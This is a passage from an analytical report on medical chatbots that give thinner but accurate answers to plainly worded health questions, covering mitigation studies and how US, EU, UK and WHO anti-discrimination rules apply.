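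Information loss scores fell by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen. These percentages understate the benefit because the lowest possible score is 1, not 0. Claude's score started 1.32 points above that minimum and fell by 0.18, which is 14% of the possible improvement.

DeepSeek's answers lost more information with the prompt than without it. In one example, its new answer to a question about how hives develop added emergency warning signs but dropped the explanation of how the body releases histamine and why antihistamines help. Xu and colleagues think the prompt sometimes made DeepSeek compress its answers. The prompt's wording may be part of the cause, because it includes an instruction not to add "complex mechanism explanations" to answers to simple, low-risk questions. Every MIRA question is low-risk, and many ask for a mechanism.

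None of these figures shows whether the gap between high- and low-literacy wording narrowed. Xu and colleagues report that gap only without the prompt. For Claude it was 0.15 points, which corresponds to scores of about 2.25 for high-literacy wording and 2.40 for low-literacy wording. Three very different outcomes would all produce Claude's new average of 2.14:

| Possible outcome | High-literacy wording | Low-literacy wording | Gap |
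|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | 2.14 | 2.14 | 0 |
| Both improve equally | 2.06 | 2.21 | 0.15 |
| The gap widens | 2.00 | 2.28 | 0.28 |

Even in the last case, people who write simply would get more information than before. If both groups improved equally, those who write simply would also get slightly more than high-literacy users originally did. But only the first outcome would mean that the prompt had solved the problem MIRA was built to measure. Xu and colleagues could tell which outcome occurred without a new experiment, because they have already scored the answers to both kinds of wording.

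### Checking answers against a list

A more direct approach would be to check each answer for required content before the user sees it. The chatbot would write a draft, a second program would compare it with a list of essential facts for that question, and the chatbot would add whatever was missing in plain words. In the bowel cancer example from the first section, the check would show that answer B doesn't mention the colonoscopy needed after an abnormal stool test. Xu and colleagues wrote such a list for each of their 60 questions, but used the lists only to score answers.

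The attraction of this design is that the list doesn't depend on how the user writes. Suppose technical questions get 75% of the essential facts and plain ones 60%, and the check finds and restores 70% of whatever is missing:

technical: 1 − 0.25 × 0.30 = 92.5%

plain: 1 − 0.40 × 0.30 = 88%

The gap falls from 15 points to 4.5, and no one is worse off. In general, a check that restores the same share of missing facts for everyone shrinks the gap by that share.

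The check has to recognise omissions, which MIRA's judge did fairly well with its lists. Covering enough questions is harder. Medical experts would need to write and update a list for every common question, with different versions for countries with different guidelines, and an error in a list would reach every user. Many real questions would not match any list. The chatbot would also have to identify the topic of a vaguely worded question before it could pick the right list, and that is likely to fail most often for the people who most need help.

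### Follow-up questions and real users

A chatbot can sometimes solve that problem by asking for missing details. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google built a chatbot that does this and had 130 US adults compare it with an ordinary one, using their own health questions. Each person tried both in random order without knowing which was which. The new chatbot asked a clarifying question in its first reply 88% of the time, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. Participants found it more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference for using either one in future.

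The way the chatbot presents its questions affects whether people answer them. In an earlier round of interviews, only one of ten people answered them directly, because the questions appeared in the middle of long answers and some people thought they were rhetorical. The final version put the questions in one column and the current answer in another. That layout may partly explain why people preferred this version to the ordinary chatbot, which had a single column.

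Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction, not accuracy. They also don't report results by education, and 61% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The study can't confirm that follow-up questions help most when a patient doesn't know which facts matter, though that would be reasonable to expect.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Google, also had clinicians judge the conversations. The researchers randomly assigned users of the Google Health app to one of two chatbots running on the same model. One had minimal instructions. The other followed a fixed sequence: it asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect at the visit, answered questions, suggested topics to raise with the doctor, and wrote a summary. The analysis covered 802 people preparing for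 medical visits.

Clinicians who didn't know the study's design rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the others, and found both kinds similarly safe. Users of the structured chatbot were also more likely to feel prepared (73.8% versus 57.0%). However, the clinicians' and users' ratings were not significantly correlated, so a patient's satisfaction didn't indicate whether the conversation was comprehensive. The clinicians reviewed only finished conversations, which excluded about four in ten.

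This is good evidence that requiring certain steps makes a chatbot more thorough with real users. It is weaker evidence about unequal answers, because all the participants spoke English and Tan and colleagues compared the two chatbots, not patients with more and less schooling. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) had a similar limitation. Its urgent-care patients used a diagnostic chatbot before seeing their doctor, but 86% of them spoke English at home, 55% reported high health literacy, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent-care patients.

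*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that recruited people whom such studies tend to miss. Of its 2,113 participants in 11 Chinese provinces, 59% were in rural areas. Patients, caregivers and health workers helped design the chatbot for users with low literacy. The team added speech recognition after a pilot in which 12 of 20 patients preferred to speak. Everyone in the trial used this chatbot, but half first got video lessons of 30 seconds or less on how to talk to it.

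The lessons raised the average score for awareness of one's own health needs from 2.34 to 2.95. People aged 40 or over gained twice as much as younger people (0.76 versus 0.38 points). But rural participants, who usually have worse access to care, gained less than urban ones (0.53 versus 0.73). That difference is only about twice its standard error, so the true difference could be much smaller. Since everyone used the same chatbot, the trial shows the effect of the lessons, not of the low-literacy design.

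## What law and regulators require

In the United States, the main law against discrimination in health care is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010. It bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Neither the law nor its regulations set a standard for how complete a medical answer must be. A patient who gets an accurate but incomplete answer therefore has to rely on rules that officials wrote for other problems, and the government narrowed some of those rules in 2026.

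### Who has to comply

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the current regulations in 2024. They apply to organisations that receive HHS funding, to HHS itself, and to bodies created under the Affordable Care Act, such as the insurance marketplaces, according to *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) in eCFR, the government's online code. Funding includes grants, loans, subsidies and insurance contracts. It also includes Medicare Part B, which pays for doctors' visits by older and disabled people, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* (2024). Any doctor or hospital that takes Medicare payments must therefore comply. If an organisation's main business is health care, the regulations cover everything it does, which would include a chatbot on its website.

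Section 1557 doesn't cover a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public and gets no HHS funding. Selling software to the government doesn't change this, because ordinary purchase contracts don't count as funding. So the law doesn't apply to most of the health questions people ask consumer chatbots.

The same model can come under the law when a hospital adopts it, because the hospital is responsible for how it uses the tool. During the rulemaking, some commenters wanted developers to share that liability, but HHS declined, according to another law firm's guide, McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* reports that HHS also refused to exempt hospitals that use a tool exactly as its developer intended, because an exemption would let hospitals and developers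 blame each other when a tool harmed someone.

### The rule on decision tools

One provision, 45 CFR 92.210, deals with "patient care decision support tools". These are any tools that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to a language model. Software for billing or scheduling doesn't count. The provision has three parts:

1. The organisation must not discriminate through its use of such tools.
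2. It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
3. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025.

A chatbot that tells patients whether to go to the emergency department is probably a decision tool, but one that only explains a vaccine may not be. A hospital would still be bound by the law in either case, because the regulations also ban discrimination generally and, separately, in telehealth, which they define broadly enough to include patient education over the internet. But the duties to look for risks and reduce them apply only to decision tools.

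HHS's 2025 letter to health care organisations, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, gives examples of reasonable efforts. Organisations could ask vendors which inputs a tool uses, read published research, let staff override the tool, and audit it in real use. HHS would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. It would also consider whether the organisation had customised the tool and whether the developer had warned the organisation about possible discrimination.

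In the letter, HHS also suggested testing whether a tool's output varies with the patient's race, sex or another protected trait. This is effectively a counterfactual audit, although HHS gave no advice on repeat runs or sample size.

HHS gives the old race-adjusted kidney equation as an example. A hospital could stop using it, or make sure that selecting "Black" didn't reduce anyone's chance of seeing a kidney specialist. If a chatbot reproduced the adjustment, as GPT-4 did, the hospital would face the same problem but might not know it, because no vendor document would list the equation as an input.

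HHS issued the letter ten days before the Biden administration ended. The letter is guidance rather than a regulation, but the duties themselves don't depend on it. According to Crowell & Moring, hospitals don't have to obtain a developer's training data. But if a hospital knows or should know that a tool could discriminate, HHS expects it to consult public sources or ask the developer. A hospital that ignores a well-known published audit will therefore find it harder to claim that its efforts were reasonable.

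### When the model infers who the patient is

The duty to identify risky tools suits older software, in which users record race by ticking a box, better than it suits language models, which take free text. If a doctor's note describes a "58-year-old Black woman", the prompt contains race, sex and age, and it would be odd to say that the tool doesn't use them. But if the only clue is a first name or a dialect, no input measures race in the ordinary sense, even if the model infers it correctly.

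The National Health Law Program, which advocates for people with low incomes, criticises this limit. It wanted the duty to cover every tool, because bias can enter through proxies (other details that correlate with race), so a hospital could delete the race field without removing the bias. HHS cautioned organisations about tools known to use indirect measures of protected traits, but only in the commentary it published with the rule. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) also noted that the rule doesn't directly address implicit bias, which the firm considers the source of much of the bias in health care AI.

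The general ban has no such limit, since it covers discrimination through any tool, whatever its inputs. Showing that a difference is "on the basis of" race is difficult, however. If a model infers from a name that a patient is Black and then gives worse advice, race caused the difference, just as it would if the prompt had stated the patient's race. If a model instead gives worse answers to questions in a dialect without inferring anything about the speaker, as OLMo-2 may do, it is responding to the wording, and the harm to Black patients is a side effect. Lawyers would normally treat this second case as disparate impact, the theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects.

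National origin may be an exception. The regulations define it to include the "linguistic characteristics of a national origin group". A patient whose English is influenced by Spanish could argue that a model that penalises such English discriminates directly by national origin. This reading is plausible, but it is uncertain how far it would extend to a chatbot's response to grammar.

### Education, income and literacy

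Section 1557 doesn't protect people from unequal treatment because of their schooling, income or health literacy. A hospital chatbot that gave fuller answers to college graduates than to people who left school at 16 wouldn't break the law for that reason alone. Nor would one that recommended more scans for high-income patients, as models did in the Mount Sinai study. Homelessness isn't a protected trait either, though it had some of the largest effects in those audits.

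Disability law helps some of these patients. The regulations require communication with disabled people to be "as effective as" communication with others, and they require free aids and services where these are necessary for equal access. Someone with dyslexia or an intellectual disability may write the kind of question that gets an incomplete answer. Because the standard is how well the communication works, the missing information should count even if every sentence in the answer is true. A patient who writes the same question because of poor schooling has no claim under these regulations.

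HHS still enforces these duties. In September it announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department (HHS, 2026). But in May it gave the organisations it funds another year to meet its accessibility standards for websites and mobile apps (HHS, 2026). Those standards mainly cover whether a disabled person can operate a page, so a chatbot could meet them and still give incomplete answers.

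### Language and machine translation

Patients with limited English have stronger rights. A covered organisation must take reasonable steps to give each of them "meaningful access". The language help it provides must be free, accurate and timely. When HHS judges whether an organisation has done enough, it must give substantial weight to how important the communication is to the patient.

Hospitals can use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review it when the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. Discharge instructions will usually meet at least one of these conditions. The rule has no exception for accurate software, so it applies even to Spanish, where clinicians and interpreters judged Claude's translations to be accurate.

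The definition of a qualified translator comes closest to setting a legal standard for completeness. A qualified translator must be able to translate "without changes, omissions, or additions". A Spanish leaflet that includes only five of the eight facts in the English original would not meet that standard, even if all five were accurate.

A chatbot that answers a Spanish question directly in Spanish may not be translating, so there may be no original to compare its answer with. The rule on human review was written for documents and fits live replies badly, because nobody can review them before the patient reads them. The hospital would still have to give the patient meaningful access. A sensible test would be to ask the same questions in English and Spanish and check both sets of answers against the same checklist, but the regulations don't require it.

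### Gender identity after *Tennessee v. Kennedy*

The 2024 regulations treated discrimination by gender identity as a form of sex discrimination. In October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi voided the provisions to the extent that they did so. In HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), published in June, the department confirmed that it cannot and will not enforce the voided parts, and that the rest of the 2024 rule remains in force. The rule on decision tools is among the parts that survive. (The online code still printed the void wording in mid-July, so a hospital that checked only there could misread its duties.)

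The Mount Sinai audits found extra mental-health referrals for transgender patients, one of the clearest findings in the research. Because of the ruling, HHS will no longer investigate such referrals as gender-identity discrimination. The provisions the court listed did not include the wording on sexual orientation, so the same unneeded referral for a bisexual patient could still break the rule.

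A final rule that HHS issued in November 2026 also weakens disability protections for people with gender dysphoria, according to *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration's Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026), a statement by the National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule.

### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

The larger change for chatbots concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS's regulations under that law had also covered neutral practices with discriminatory effects. On 23 July 2026, HHS announced that it was ending this form of liability, and the change took effect the next day.

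Under the old test, a statistical gap alone didn't make a practice unlawful. According to EducationCounsel (2026), an education policy consultancy, the government first had to show that a neutral practice caused a significant disparity by race, colour or national origin. The practice was then unlawful if it served no legitimate purpose, or if an alternative would serve its purpose at least as well with a smaller disparity.

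HHS justified dropping the test by arguing that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, so the regulations went further than the statute. It also argued that fear of enforcement pushed organisations towards "racial balancing", meaning decisions based on race to make their numbers look better. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, quotes further reasons from the rule, including constitutional concerns, confusion and the cost of compliance. President Trump had ordered agencies in April 2025 to move away from disparate-impact liability, and the Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its own Title VI regulations that December. HHS said it would have dropped the test even without the order.

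In *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* (2026), the health law professor Sara Rosenbaum disputes the reading of the law behind the Justice Department's rule, which HHS also relied on. She points out that the statute bans "discrimination" without limiting it to intentional acts. She adds that the first regulations, which officials wrote just after Congress passed the law, covered discriminatory effects. A 2026 rule in the Federal Register confirms that the December 1964 regulations did so, though in only one provision.

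The Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) partly supports each side. The Court treated Title VI itself as banning only intentional discrimination, which supports HHS. But it assumed, without deciding, that agencies' regulations could go further, as they had for decades. The decision also barred individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI, so only the government could enforce the disparate-impact test. Now that HHS has dropped the test, patients harmed by disparate impact effectively have no remedy under Title VI, as LeadingAge notes.

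Critics also object to the practical effects. EducationCounsel argues that the test was essential because explicit evidence of intent can be hard to find. The National Health Law Program warned in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* that people with limited English would be among those who lose protection. HHS and the Justice Department both skipped the usual public comment period. HHS cited a legal exception for matters concerning grants, benefits and contracts.

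The worry about racial balancing applies to some remedies for a chatbot more than others. A hospital could respond to a statistic that shows a racial gap by adjusting answers according to patients' race, or by making the better-served group's answers worse. Both would be bad, and the first could be unlawful. But a hospital could also add the missing facts to every answer. That would narrow the gap without classifying anyone by race, so the government's objection hardly applies to it.

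### What HHS can still enforce

The July rule changed only the text of the Title VI regulations, but it also ended the effects test for race, colour and national origin under the Section 1557 regulations. Those regulations require organisations to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, which included the effects test until HHS deleted it.

Rosenbaum argues that disparate impact is a core feature of Section 1557 itself. If courts agreed, claims based on effects could survive without the regulation. The opposing argument is that Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI and so is subject to Title VI's limits. The disability and age laws have their own regulations, which the July rule did not change.

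The table applies the rules to some of the problems that researchers have found or tested for.

| Problem | Position under HHS's rules |
|---|---|
| Advice gets worse when the prompt states that the patient is Black | Still covered if HHS treats it as intentional discrimination |
| Plain wording gets thinner answers, which affects more Black and Hispanic patients | The effects test that fitted this case is gone |
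| A transgender patient gets an unneeded mental-health referral | HHS won't enforce the gender-identity provisions |
| A bisexual patient gets the same referral | The wording on sexual orientation remains |
| A patient with dyslexia gets a less useful answer | The duty of effective communication remains |
| A hospital sends out unreviewed machine translations of discharge instructions | The duty of human review remains |

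Courts usually treat a policy that openly classifies people by race as intentional discrimination, whether or not anyone meant harm. The old equation for estimating kidney function fits that description because it includes a term for race. A language model has no written policy, and nobody at the hospital may have known that it responded to race. A hospital that keeps using the model after an audit clearly shows that it does would be in a weaker legal position than one that never had reason to suspect a problem.

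HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when deciding whether discrimination was intentional. HHS (2026) found in September that admissions at Duke University's medical school violated both Title VI and Section 1557. Recent cases like this suggest that HHS could also investigate a hospital that tried to close a gap by giving its chatbot different instructions for different races.

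If HHS finds a violation, it normally seeks a voluntary agreement first and can ultimately cut off funding. Patients have also won private claims under Section 1557, according to McDermott Will & Emery.

### US rules for the software itself

Section 1557 governs how hospitals use software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, which depends largely on what the maker intends it to do. Since 2016, federal law has excluded from the definition of a device some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis for each recommendation. The exclusion doesn't cover software that gives patients advice on diagnosis or treatment. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance and loosened its approach to some tools for clinicians, but it could not change this limit, which is in the statute.

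Consumer chatbots can also stay outside device regulation by disclaiming a medical purpose. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. If the FDA accepts such a statement, the company doesn't have to show the agency how well the chatbot's answers work for any patients.

For AI that counts as a medical device, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance recommends reporting performance separately for relevant groups, such as by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The performance measures it discusses are mainly suited to detecting or predicting disease. A missing warning could count if it made the device unsafe, but the draft doesn't include a way to score how complete an explanation is.

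A 2024 federal rule on health records software requires certain developers to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they supply, including how they tested the tools for validity and fairness. The compliance date was 31 December 2024, according to McDermott Will & Emery. The rule does not require the tools to achieve any particular result, and it applies more to predictions and recommendations than to how complete an explanation is. In December 2025, the responsible federal office proposed removing these disclosure requirements.

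State laws vary widely. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities to label AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the messages. A message with the label and instructions complies even if its answer is thin. Since January 2026, Texas has banned AI systems developed or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but under its law a disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove intent. Neither law requires performance results broken down by patient group.

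Other state laws could fill part of the gap that HHS left. The National Law Review notes that some states' antidiscrimination laws still include liability for disparate impact. California's regulations for state-funded programmes are an example. If a neutral chatbot affected racial groups unequally, a patient in California might have a claim that a patient in Texas would not.

### Europe, the United Kingdom and the WHO

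The European Union's AI Act (2024) places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical chatbot can count as high-risk either because it is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment or because it sorts emergency patients by urgency. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't become high-risk merely because people ask it about their health. Its provider mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and must also meet separate duties for the underlying model.

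The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for emergency triage systems and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

The EU AI Act goes further than US law on how systems perform for different groups. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. Where appropriate, their instructions for use must also describe how the system performs for the specific groups it is meant to serve. Low-literacy patients could be such a group, since the wording isn't limited to protected traits. The Act applies the word "complete" to training data and to the instructions given to hospitals, but it sets no test of whether the answer a patient reads is complete.

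In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 still covers indirect discrimination, which is close to the American idea of disparate impact. A service provider breaks the law if a neutral practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the provider can't show that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This applies to private companies and the National Health Service (NHS), and to both free and paid services. Getting less information than other patients could be a disadvantage, even if all of it is true.

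The Equality Act 2010 protects characteristics including race, disability, sex and gender reassignment, but not education or income. Public bodies must also consider equality when they make decisions. This gives an NHS hospital a reason to ask for results by patient group before buying a chatbot, though the Act doesn't specifically require it to. In Scotland and Wales, certain public bodies have a separate duty to consider social and economic disadvantage when they make strategic decisions.

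The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, regulates software with a medical purpose as a medical device. In 2021 it published principles for machine learning in medical devices jointly with the FDA and Health Canada. The principles, which are not binding, include telling users how a model performs for appropriate subgroups. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

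The World Health Organization (WHO) comes closest to addressing the whole problem. Its 2024 guidance on large AI models in health lists incomplete statements as a risk, along with false and biased ones. It recommends that governments require independent audits after a model's release, with published results broken down by type of user, such as by age, race or disability. The guidance is not binding on governments, and it doesn't define how to measure completeness.

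### A hospital chatbot with true but thinner answers

Suppose a US hospital that takes Medicare puts a chatbot on its website to explain screening and test results. An audit finds no false statements, but the answers contain 85% of the essential facts when the question uses medical vocabulary and 70% when it uses plain or misspelt words. This gap is larger than MIRA's results suggest. The fact most often missing is that an abnormal stool test needs a follow-up colonoscopy.

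The hospital hasn't violated Section 1557 just by serving less literate patients worse. The gap may also affect racial groups unequally, depending on how patients in each group write their questions. We can illustrate this roughly by assuming that people at the lowest level of the 2003 US literacy survey write the plain questions and everyone else writes the technical ones.

| Patients | Share who get the thinner answers | Average completeness |
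|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 83.7% |
| Black | 24% | 81.4% |
| Hispanic | 41% | 78.9% |

Hispanic patients are more than four times as likely as White patients to get the less detailed answers, but the averages differ by less than five percentage points, which the hospital's lawyers might call trivial. The outcome of a disparate-impact case could have depended on which of these two measures was used.

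Before July 2026, HHS could have used the second measure to argue that the disparity was significant. The hospital would have replied that simple answers serve a legitimate purpose, because patients need to understand them. HHS could then have pointed to the alternative of keeping the plain words and checking each answer against a list of essential facts. If that worked as well and reduced the disparity, the hospital would probably have lost.

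Now HHS would have to show that the hospital intended to discriminate. The audit alone wouldn't prove this, because under Supreme Court precedent on equal protection, knowing that a policy will harm one group more is different from choosing it for that reason. Emails showing that managers rejected a cheap fix because of which patients it would help would be much stronger evidence.

The rule on decision tools might not help either. If the chatbot receives only the question, it has no input that measures a protected trait, so the duty to reduce risks may not apply. The duty does apply if the hospital connects the chatbot to medical records that include race, sex and age. But the hospital could change the race field in a set of test cases, find that the answers stay the same, and report that the chatbot had passed, even if patients who write plainly still got less detailed answers.

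Individual patients could have better claims. A patient with dyslexia could argue that the hospital's communication was less effective for them because of their disability. A patient with limited English could argue that the hospital had not provided meaningful access, especially if it offered no interpreter or other language help.

Ordinary negligence law could matter more than any of these rules. Suppose a patient has an abnormal stool test, asks the chatbot what to do, and delays a colonoscopy because the answer didn't mention one. If the delay allows a cancer to spread, the patient could argue that the hospital failed to provide reasonable care, whether or not other patients received a better answer. But this remedy comes only after serious harm, and the patient would have to prove that the omission caused it.

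If a London hospital used the same chatbot, a Black or disabled patient could argue that its less complete answers put people like them at a particular disadvantage, and the hospital would have to justify the practice. Using plain language to help patients would be a legitimate aim, but the omissions would be hard to call proportionate, because the hospital could give the missing information in words almost anyone can follow: "If the stool test is abnormal, you need a colonoscopy."
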